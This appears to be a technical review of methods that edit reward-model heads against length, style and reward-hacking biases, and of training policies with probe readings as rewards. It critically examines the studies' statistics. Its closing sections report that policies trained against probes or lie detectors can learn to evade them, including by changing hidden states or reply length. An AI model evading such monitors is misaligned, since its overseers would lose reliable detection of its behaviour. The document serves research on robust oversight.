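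Iterative projection often needs more than one round because it removes the classifier's direction (a filter) rather than the mean difference (a pattern). In the earlier example with Δμ = (1, 1), the discriminant had a cosine of 0.75 with the mean difference. Removing the discriminant leaves about two thirds of the mean difference's length (√(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66), so the averages still differ and a second classifier may succeed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this on word vectors, where a single projection along the mean difference guarded against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

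The second classifier's performance thus depends on the angle between the filter and the pattern, as well as on the bias. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, this classifier still had an AUROC of 0.77 for length. Fein and colleagues suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions, but a large angle would also keep the AUROC high.

"Low" and "high" complexity are therefore best understood as describing how well one edit worked, with particular contrast pairs, at the last layer of particular models. The results vary too much between models for complexity to be a property of the bias alone. Removing the direction reduces position bias in DeBERTa but hardly at all in Skywork-Llama-8B, and the confidence edit helps one Skywork model and harms another.

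A more direct test of complexity would compute the mean difference separately for maths, factual questions and open-ended requests, and compare the resulting directions. If the directions are similar, one direction represents the property across contexts. Even length may not be simple by this test, because Fein and colleagues fitted a new length direction to replies to general prompts before running best-of-N tests on such prompts, instead of reusing the one from maths.

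## Reward hacking as several directions

Fein and colleagues removed one direction for each bias. But a reply can get an undeserved high score in many ways, and a reward model that is robust to one of them may be vulnerable to another. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) estimates a direction for each of several kinds of reward hacking and removes them all from the reward-head vector at once.

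### How HARVE edits the reward head

The method needs pairs that consist of a good reply and a hacked version of it, sorted by type of hacking. It has four steps:

1. For each type k, score about 20 training pairs and keep only those in which the reward model scores the hacked reply higher (the fooled pairs).
2. Compute the mean-difference direction v_k from the good to the hacked replies in these pairs.
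3. Take the subspace that the directions span, which contains every weighted sum of them. Let P be the matrix that turns any vector into its part inside this subspace.
4. Replace the reward-head vector with

w_new = w_r − α P w_r

where α sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the model stays the same.

Projecting onto the subspace matters because the directions overlap. Suppose w_r = (1, 1, 1), v_1 = (1, 0, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two directions span the plane of the first two coordinates, so P w_r = (1, 1, 0), and α = 1 leaves the head (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the part of w_r along each direction separately would remove the overlap twice and leave (−0.84, −0.12, 1), which gives the first two coordinates negative weights.

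A strength above 1 also produces penalties. With α = 1.25, the edited head is (−0.25, −0.25, 1). Because every v_k lies inside the subspace,

w_new · v_k = (1 − α)(w_r · v_k)

At α = 1, the two replies in the fooled training pairs of each type therefore score the same on average, and above 1 the good replies score higher. The chosen strengths range from 1.10 to 2.50, so in practice HARVE makes a model penalise its hacking directions, along with anything harmless they also contain, rather than just removing their effect on the score.

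### Thirteen types of hacking

Liu, Bo and colleagues built a benchmark called RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs in 13 types. Eight types, with 784 pairs, come from law, policy and compliance:

- invented court cases
- heavier legal jargon
- extra citations that don't support the argument
- a missing element of a legal test
- a reversed burden of proof
- reasoning bent towards the outcome the user wants
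- disclaimers in place of an answer
- missing hedges, such as a deleted "likely"

Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good replies, GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked replies are on average only 1 percent longer than the good ones. The other five types, with 419 pairs, come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following. Their bad replies answer a different prompt or contain errors that polished writing makes hard to notice.

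The pairs don't always isolate one kind of hacking. In the paper's example, a tenant asks what defences they have against eviction and which procedural steps to take. The hacked reply adds an invented case and also drops the advice to file a response with the court and attend the hearings. A direction derived from pairs like this may partly represent missing advice.

Before any edit, eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good reply in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of test pairs. Their weaknesses differ greatly. On invented cases, InternLM2 20B was right 98.4 percent of the time and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B only 33.9 percent. GRM 3B, a model based on Llama 3.2, was right in every pair where the burden of proof was reversed, but in only 21.4 percent of pairs where the hacked reply had lost its hedges. This low score fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models prefer direct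 answers to hedged ones.

### Results on eight reward models

Liu, Bo and colleagues targeted the three or four professional types on which each model did worst in the training pairs. The table shows how often, in percent, each model preferred the good reply before and after the edit. RM-Bench Hard is a separate test.

| Model | α | Targeted types | Other types | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
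| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
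| Skywork v0.2 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |
| Mean | | 62.3 → 86.2 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 61.7 |

The paper's text reports an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted types, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning baselines. The table gives 24.0 and 16.6 points, so the text may describe an earlier version of the experiment. Either way, the gain is large, and it was measured on test pairs not used to compute the directions.

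The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative. HARVE's strength was tuned separately for each model, while both fine-tuning baselines used one fixed learning rate. The baselines were trained for three passes over fewer than 1,000 pairs, with the reward head frozen. In six of the eight models, the stronger baseline raised accuracy on the targeted types by less than 8 points.

According to the text, HARVE improved all eight models on the other types, but the table shows losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them (GRM 3B, Skywork v0.2 8B and InternLM2 20B). The stronger fine-tuning baseline did less than HARVE for the targeted types, but it improved all eight models on the other types, by an average of 2.2 points compared with 1.0 for HARVE.

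The text gives the average gain on RM-Bench as 2.4 points, but the table implies 5.3. RM-Mistral accounts for about half of the 5.3-point average, and the other seven models gained 3.1 points on average. RM-Bench is not a fully independent test, because Liu, Bo and colleagues considered its results when they chose α.

A gain on RM-Bench Hard can also be misleading. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt a correct and an incorrect reply, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In a Hard pair, the incorrect reply is always in the more elaborate style, so a model that simply prefers plain replies will score well.

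| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The two models are about equally good at judging content when the styles match (Normal), but their Hard accuracy differs by 34.5 points. RM-Mistral's starting figure is higher in the HARVE paper because that paper averages over pairs, not subject areas. HARVE raised RM-Mistral's Hard accuracy by 20.7 points with α = 2.50, which reverses the sign of the targeted component and makes it 1.5 times its original size. Without Easy and Normal results, we can't tell how much of this gain comes from better judgment of content and how much from a new bias against elaborate replies.

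### What keeping the fooled pairs guarantees

To see when an edit helps, let Δh be the good reply's state minus the hacked reply's. The good reply's margin is w_r · Δh, which is negative when the model is fooled. Removing one unit direction v with strength α changes the margin by

−α (w_r · v)(v · Δh)

The change is positive if the head rewards v and the hacked reply lies further along v than the good one. Liu, Bo and colleagues present evidence for the first condition. The average cosine between the hacked-minus-good direction and w_r is −0.05 using all the training pairs, but 0.24 using only the fooled pairs. They conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards in hacked replies.

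However, the filter guaranteed the positive sign. The dot product of w_r with a hacked-minus-good difference is how much higher the hacked reply scores, and the filter keeps only pairs in which the hacked reply scores higher. The average of these differences must therefore have a positive dot product with w_r, whatever the pairs contain. All 31 directions in the study have a positive cosine with w_r after filtering, compared with 14 before.

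A cosine of 0.24 is not convincing evidence either, because it could arise without any consistent hacking direction. Suppose the differences were pure noise that varied equally along 100 dimensions, one of them along w_r. Averaging nine differences that happened to favor the hacked reply would give a cosine of about 0.23. The directions in the study come from 3 to 20 fooled pairs, with a mean of 9.1. The figure of 100 is an assumption, since we don't know how many dimensions the real differences occupy. A useful control would apply the same filter to pairs of ordinary replies with randomly assigned labels.

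In the 17 cases with a negative cosine before filtering, the good replies scored higher on average, even though these were the model's weakest types. Without the filter, the direction would have been computed from all the pairs, and removing it would have taken away that lead.

The gains on new pairs are much better evidence that the directions represent something real. The filter guarantees that w_r · v is positive, but not that new hacked replies lie further along v. If the directions were mostly noise, the edit would help some new pairs and harm others, and an average gain of over 20 points would be very unlikely.

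Averages from three or four different sets of examples will almost always span three or four dimensions, because the procedure discards a dimension only when the directions are almost exactly linearly dependent. The paper doesn't compare the subspace with a single direction averaged over all the fooled pairs, so its results don't show that the edit needs several directions or that reward hacking is inherently multidimensional. The same comparison is missing for policies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which studies one model in coding tasks, uses a single direction and mentions removing a subspace only as a possible extension.

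### A direction and its parts

To see what the hacking directions contain, Liu, Bo and colleagues also computed a style direction by contrasting the longest quarter of good replies with the shortest, using types that the edit didn't target. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this style direction, so about 16 percent of their squared length lies along it.

They argue that this direction represents polish and elaboration more than literal length, because the average correlation between readings along it and differences in token count was only 0.20. But the pairs were matched for length, so token counts had little room to vary. For invented cases, where the hacked replies were 36 to 44 tokens longer, the correlation was 0.74 in one model and 0.60 in another. For extra citations, where the hacked replies were also longer, it was near zero in four of seven models. Length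 is evidently part of the style direction, to a varying degree.

Liu, Bo and colleagues next removed the style direction alone, the rest of the hacking direction alone, and the full hacking direction. Accuracy on the targeted types fell by 0.81 points in the first case, rose by 5.32 in the second, and rose by 16.67 in the third. Because removing the full direction raised accuracy by far more than the first two changes combined (4.51 points), they conclude that reward hacking arises from "jointly interacting residual-stream directions".

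The margin formula gives a simpler explanation. Write the hacking direction as v = c s + q r, where s is the style direction, r is a perpendicular unit vector for the rest, and c² + q² = 1. Then

(w_r · v)(v · Δh) = c² (w_r · s)(s · Δh) + q² (w_r · r)(r · Δh) + cq [(w_r · s)(r · Δh) + (w_r · r)(s · Δh)]

The first two terms are scaled-down versions of the effects of removing s and r separately. The terms in square brackets appear only when one removes the mixture, and they can be large even though the head is linear.

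For example, let s = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The head is w_r = (2, 0, 1), so it rewards style and gives r no weight. In one pair, the good and hacked replies have the same style, but the hacked reply has more of r and of a third property, so Δh = (0, −1, −0.5).

| Removed (α = 1) | Edited head | Good reply's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 1) | −0.5 |
| s | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 |
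| r | (2, 0, 1) | −0.5 |
| s and r | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 |
| v | (1.28, −0.96, 1) | +0.46 |

Removing either part, or both, leaves the outcome unchanged, but removing the mixture v corrects it by giving r a negative weight that the original head didn't have. The three coordinates don't interact inside the model, because they only add to the score. The experiment's label for removing v is "joint", but this removes one direction, not the plane that contains both parts. Removing the plane would change every margin by exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

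Accuracy can also produce a surplus even when two changes don't interact. If a margin is −0.5 and each change adds 0.3, neither corrects the ranking alone, but both together do. Evidence of interaction would have to come from edits at an earlier layer.

### Choosing edits for new data

HARVE needs examples of each kind of hacking and applies the same edit to every dataset. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) prepares several edits in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset, without data on which replies people prefer there. Like HARVE, it changes only w_r.

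Liu, Miao and colleagues train an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected replies. They reserve one coordinate for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. During training, the length coordinate has to follow differences in word count, and it also has to rise when a reply is rewritten to be longer and fall when it is rewritten to be shorter. The other coordinates are trained with similar text measures and, except for hedging, with rewritten replies. An extra coordinate absorbs whatever all the rewrites have in common.

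The coordinate z_a serves to detect attribute a. The direction for the edit is the covariance between the state and that coordinate over about 54,000 training examples:

C_a = Cov(h, z_a)

The edited head is

w_a = w_r − λ [(w_r · C_a) / (C_a · C_a)] C_a

The covariance of a score w · h with z_a is w · C_a, so the edit multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ = 1, the score no longer has a linear association with the attribute's coordinate on the training data, and with λ above 1 the association reverses.

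BiasReducer takes its idea from *LEACE* but edits the reward head differently. LEACE first rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the smallest change that removes the association. For a reward head, this means subtracting a multiple of Σ⁻¹C_a, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. BiasReducer skips the rescaling and subtracts a multiple of C_a itself. This makes the smallest change to the weights that removes the association, while the LEACE edit makes the smallest change to the scores. For example, if Σ = diag(4, 0.25), C_a = (1, 1) and w_r = (1, 0), BiasReducer changes the head to (0.5, −0.5) and LEACE changes it to (0.94, −0.94). Both edits remove the association, but the variance of the change in scores is 1.06 for BiasReducer and 0.24 for LEACE.

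Liu, Miao and colleagues set λ by trying 12 values from 0.125 to 2. They pick the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points on about 13,000 held-out preference pairs. The strength of the edit therefore depends on how much the model can be edited before its accuracy drops too far, not on the size of its bias.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by the absolute covariance between the original score and z_a, ranks them again by how much the prepared edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One variant applies only the top edit. The other combines up to four, weakening or skipping edits where necessary to keep the total loss on the held-out pairs within 2 points.

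These rankings measure how much the score depends on an attribute, but they don't show whether it should depend on it. If longer replies are better in a new dataset, length may rank first and the edit will remove a useful signal. The 2-point limit provides some protection, but only on data similar to the original preference pairs.

### Adaptive and fixed edits compared

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, such as an authoritative or sentimental tone. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which the reply people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much Markdown. The table gives the average original accuracy in percent and the gain from each method in points. RRM is a fine-tuning method that adds artificial preference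 pairs. For each model, the fixed edit uses the attribute whose edit did best on the original preference data.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | Fixed edit | One adaptive edit | Up to four adaptive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | +4.8 | +10.1 | +15.7 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | +4.6 | +1.0 | +6.0 | +6.9 |

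The fair test of adaptation compares one adaptive edit with one fixed edit. Adapting helped considerably on two benchmarks and was slightly worse on RM-Bench Hard. Results also vary by model, and in GRM 3B the fixed edit gained more than either adaptive variant on both RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict. The four-edit variant did best on average, but part of its advantage may come from using more edits. The paper doesn't compare it with a fixed set of four, which would be the right comparison.

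It doesn't compare BiasReducer with HARVE either. Both papers tested RM-Mistral on RM-Bench Hard, starting from nearly the same accuracy. HARVE raised accuracy by 20.7 points, and BiasReducer's four edits raised it by 10.7. But HARVE's strength was chosen with reference to RM-Bench, while BiasReducer used the benchmark's replies without their labels.

Arena-StyleConflict has a more extreme form of RM-Bench Hard's weakness, since a model that always chose the shorter reply would score 100 percent. In Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method chose the length edit with λ = 1.5, which reverses the model's association between length and score. This gained 16.4 points. Neutralizing the association with λ = 1 gained only 4.0, so most of the improvement came from reversing it. JudgeBiasBench and the limit on lost accuracy are better evidence that the edits didn't just replace one bias with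 its opposite.

### What the named edits remove

The encoder's coordinates match their names moderately well. On held-out pairs, they correlated with the measured attributes at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the edit uses C_a, which is a broader direction than the coordinate's own. If the encoder's decoder reconstructs a state as a sum of coordinates z_i times directions d_i, then

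C_a ≈ Σ Cov(z_i, z_a) d_i

The length edit therefore includes a share of the direction for every coordinate that varies with length, such as formatting, which may be why the edit works. When Liu, Miao and colleagues replaced C_a with the attribute's own decoder direction d_a, the average gains from a single edit fell to 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Computing C_a from differences within pairs instead of from individual replies lowered the average gain on Arena-StyleConflict by more than 14 points. This drop is surprising, given the usual advantages of pairing. The experiment doesn't explain it, but it suggests that the most effective direction for an edit isn't always the one with the clearest interpretation.

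Two further results show that the gains are weak evidence that the directions are named correctly. RM-Bench Hard varies length and Markdown, yet the method ranked sycophancy first for Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the sycophancy edit raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points. Liu, Miao and colleagues retrained the encoder without the text measures, which lowered the average correlation between coordinates and attributes from 0.55 to 0.17. The four-edit variant still gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict. Most of the gain disappeared only on JudgeBiasBench, which tests specific qualities separately. There it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

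## From a changed score to a changed policy

HARVE and BiasReducer change how a reward model ranks replies. Users notice a difference only if someone then uses the edited score to select replies or train a policy. Both uses favor the highest-scoring replies, so behaviour can change much more than the change in average scores suggests.

### Why selection magnifies small effects

Suppose 1 percent of a policy's replies contain a phrase that adds 3 points to the score, and scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The phrase raises the average score by only 0.03 points. But a set of 64 replies to one prompt has a 47 percent chance of including at least one with the phrase, and best-of-64 selection, which keeps the highest-scoring reply, would pick a reply with the phrase about 37 percent of the time.

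Selection also magnifies weak correlations. On average, the highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. If score and length are jointly normal and correlate at 0.10 among the replies to a prompt, length accounts for 1 percent of the variance in scores, but the highest-scoring of 64 replies will still average 0.23 standard deviations longer than the mean.

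Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes which replies the policy writes. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy it started as. The best possible policy under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.02, training to the optimum multiplies a reply's odds against its rival by e⁵, or about 148, if the reply scores only 0.1 points higher. Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

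### Best-of-64 tests of the length edit

Fein and colleagues tested whether removing a length direction changes which replies a reward model selects. They generated 64 replies per prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used each of their five reward models to select one, before and after the edit. The prompts were 512 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and 807 GSM8K maths questions, none of which they had used to fit the directions.

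The table shows the correlation between score and length among replies to the same prompt. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often a judge preferred the edited model's choice to the original model's, with a statistical adjustment for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval: correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
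| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The average absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The edit therefore worked as intended, but the selected replies were hardly better. Average GSM8K accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models had almost no length bias to remove on these questions.

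On AlpacaEval, the edit helped four models slightly and harmed the AllenAI model. That model's correlation with length moved towards zero, but the judge preferred its new choices only 46.2 percent of the time. Its length direction probably also contained something that had helped it choose well.

Fein and colleagues compared the edit with a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the typical score at each length over replies to all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the correlation between length and score over the whole dataset from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. This is probably because some prompts draw replies that are both longer and higher-scoring. Subtracting that trend penalises length even among replies to a single prompt, where scores may not have risen with length. Selecting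 a reply depends only on comparisons within a prompt, so the correlation over the whole dataset was the wrong measure of success.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing one bias from the score can also change how strongly the policy shows other biases. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" when the change is harmful or useless. They explain it with a simplified model in which the score is a weighted sum of a few features of the reply. If those features are normally distributed under the reference policy, with means of zero and covariance Σ, training to the optimum moves their means to Σc/β, where c is the vector of weights.

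For example, suppose the features are length, confidence and quality, each with variance 1 and weight 1, and β is 1. Suppose also that longer replies contain more hedging and are somewhat better, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality. The table shows the resulting averages.

| Policy | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the original score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
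| Trained with the weight on length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Confidence doubles although its weight in the score is unchanged. The reward for length had limited confidence, because longer replies hedge more. The replies are also shorter than the reference policy's, even though the edited score gives length no weight, because shorter replies tend to be more confident. Quality falls because the policy is no longer rewarded for writing longer replies, which were also better.

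The same edit, removing the reward for length, could raise quality with a reference policy whose longer replies were worse. Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence on the reference policy in their impossibility proof, which keeps the reward model, the edit and the benchmark fixed and varies only the reference policy. One policy improves with no change in other biases, another improves while a second bias shifts, a third gets worse while a second bias shifts, and a fourth only gets worse. A benchmark of fixed replies gives the same result in all four cases, even if it includes each reply's true quality. The proof shows that such a benchmark can't rule out these failures, but not how common they are.

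### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several replies per prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score. The table gives averages over four training runs for each λ. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives for its own answer to a TriviaQA question.

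| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened replies, but at λ = 8 the policy was also more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty caused neither problem. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

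Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because reward models favor confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, but about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused either change. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and penalized the token count instead of removing a direction.

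Length is also linked to sycophancy, at least in some replies. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although their training experiment found no such effect on its own measure of sycophancy.

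### Testing an edit on the replies it produces

Lamparth and colleagues propose evaluating an edited reward model on the replies it leads to. Developers should use the model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, then measure how the edit changed the replies' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

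A second theorem shows that such measurements can distinguish the four outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other biases. The method can't detect a shift in an unmeasured bias, and it needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which is hard to find for open-ended requests.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting how much an edit changes the spread of scores. Removing the hedging direction, for example, shrank one Skywork model's average score gap to about a quarter. Dividing every score by four wouldn't affect best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, it would have the same effect as multiplying β by four, unless the training method rescales the scores.

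Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. For edits to the reward head, even the basic tests are mostly missing. Fein and colleagues ran best-of-N tests only for length, did not measure other biases in the selected replies, and did not train a policy. They therefore have no evidence on how their edits for hedging, stated confidence, answer position or agreement would affect behaviour.

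Liu, Bo and colleagues tested HARVE's edited heads only as scorers, on RewardHackBench and RM-Bench. They did not use the heads to select a policy's replies or to train a policy. Because the edited heads penalise directions that overlap with style, a policy trained on the edited score might learn to write unusually plain replies instead of more accurate ones. The gains for BiasReducer and SteerRM are also in accuracy on fixed pairs of replies.

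### Readings as the reward

Developers can also use readings as the reward itself, without a separate reward model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. The probes are small networks that combine information from several tokens, so they are more flexible than a single direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided their training labels, partly with the help of web search.

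One probe finds factual claims in a reply, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability is high, the system prompts the policy to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the error. The policy's reward is this estimate multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

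During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states.

After 360 training steps, the complete system, which chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58 percent. The trained policy's own replies accounted for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing, which made the rest of the reply more accurate, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31 percent. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require training on the readings.

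Without inserted corrections, the policy averaged 63.4 claims per reply, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not improve simply by making fewer claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The readings also appear to have stayed valid. When the reward probes chose among 32 corrections, they did about as well with the trained policy's hidden states as with the original model's. But this check used only one training run, and Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. The policy could have learned to exploit errors that Gemini and the probes share, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. They acknowledge that longer training might teach the policy to evade the probes.

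Readings can fail quickly when training acts on the hidden states directly. Fel and colleagues trained language models with a penalty based on a probe for harmful answers. When they used the reading only as a reward, the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 after training without the penalty. When they let gradients pass through the probe, each update could move the hidden states to lower the reading, and the AUROC fell to 0.58 to 0.64 within 50 updates. A newly fitted probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the models still represented harmfulness, but the old direction no longer detected it well. After 400 updates in a Mistral model, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually gave harmful answers lower readings than safe ones.

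Other studies also find that the result depends on how the training works. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that when Cundy and Gleave trained with a lie detector, some setups produced honesty and others produced better evasion of the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) therefore tests both whether behaviour improves and whether the unwanted property remains detectable.

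A policy can also evade a probe by changing only the text it writes. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that read only the last token, or the average over all tokens, were highly sensitive to length, and policies easily evaded them as replies grew longer during training.
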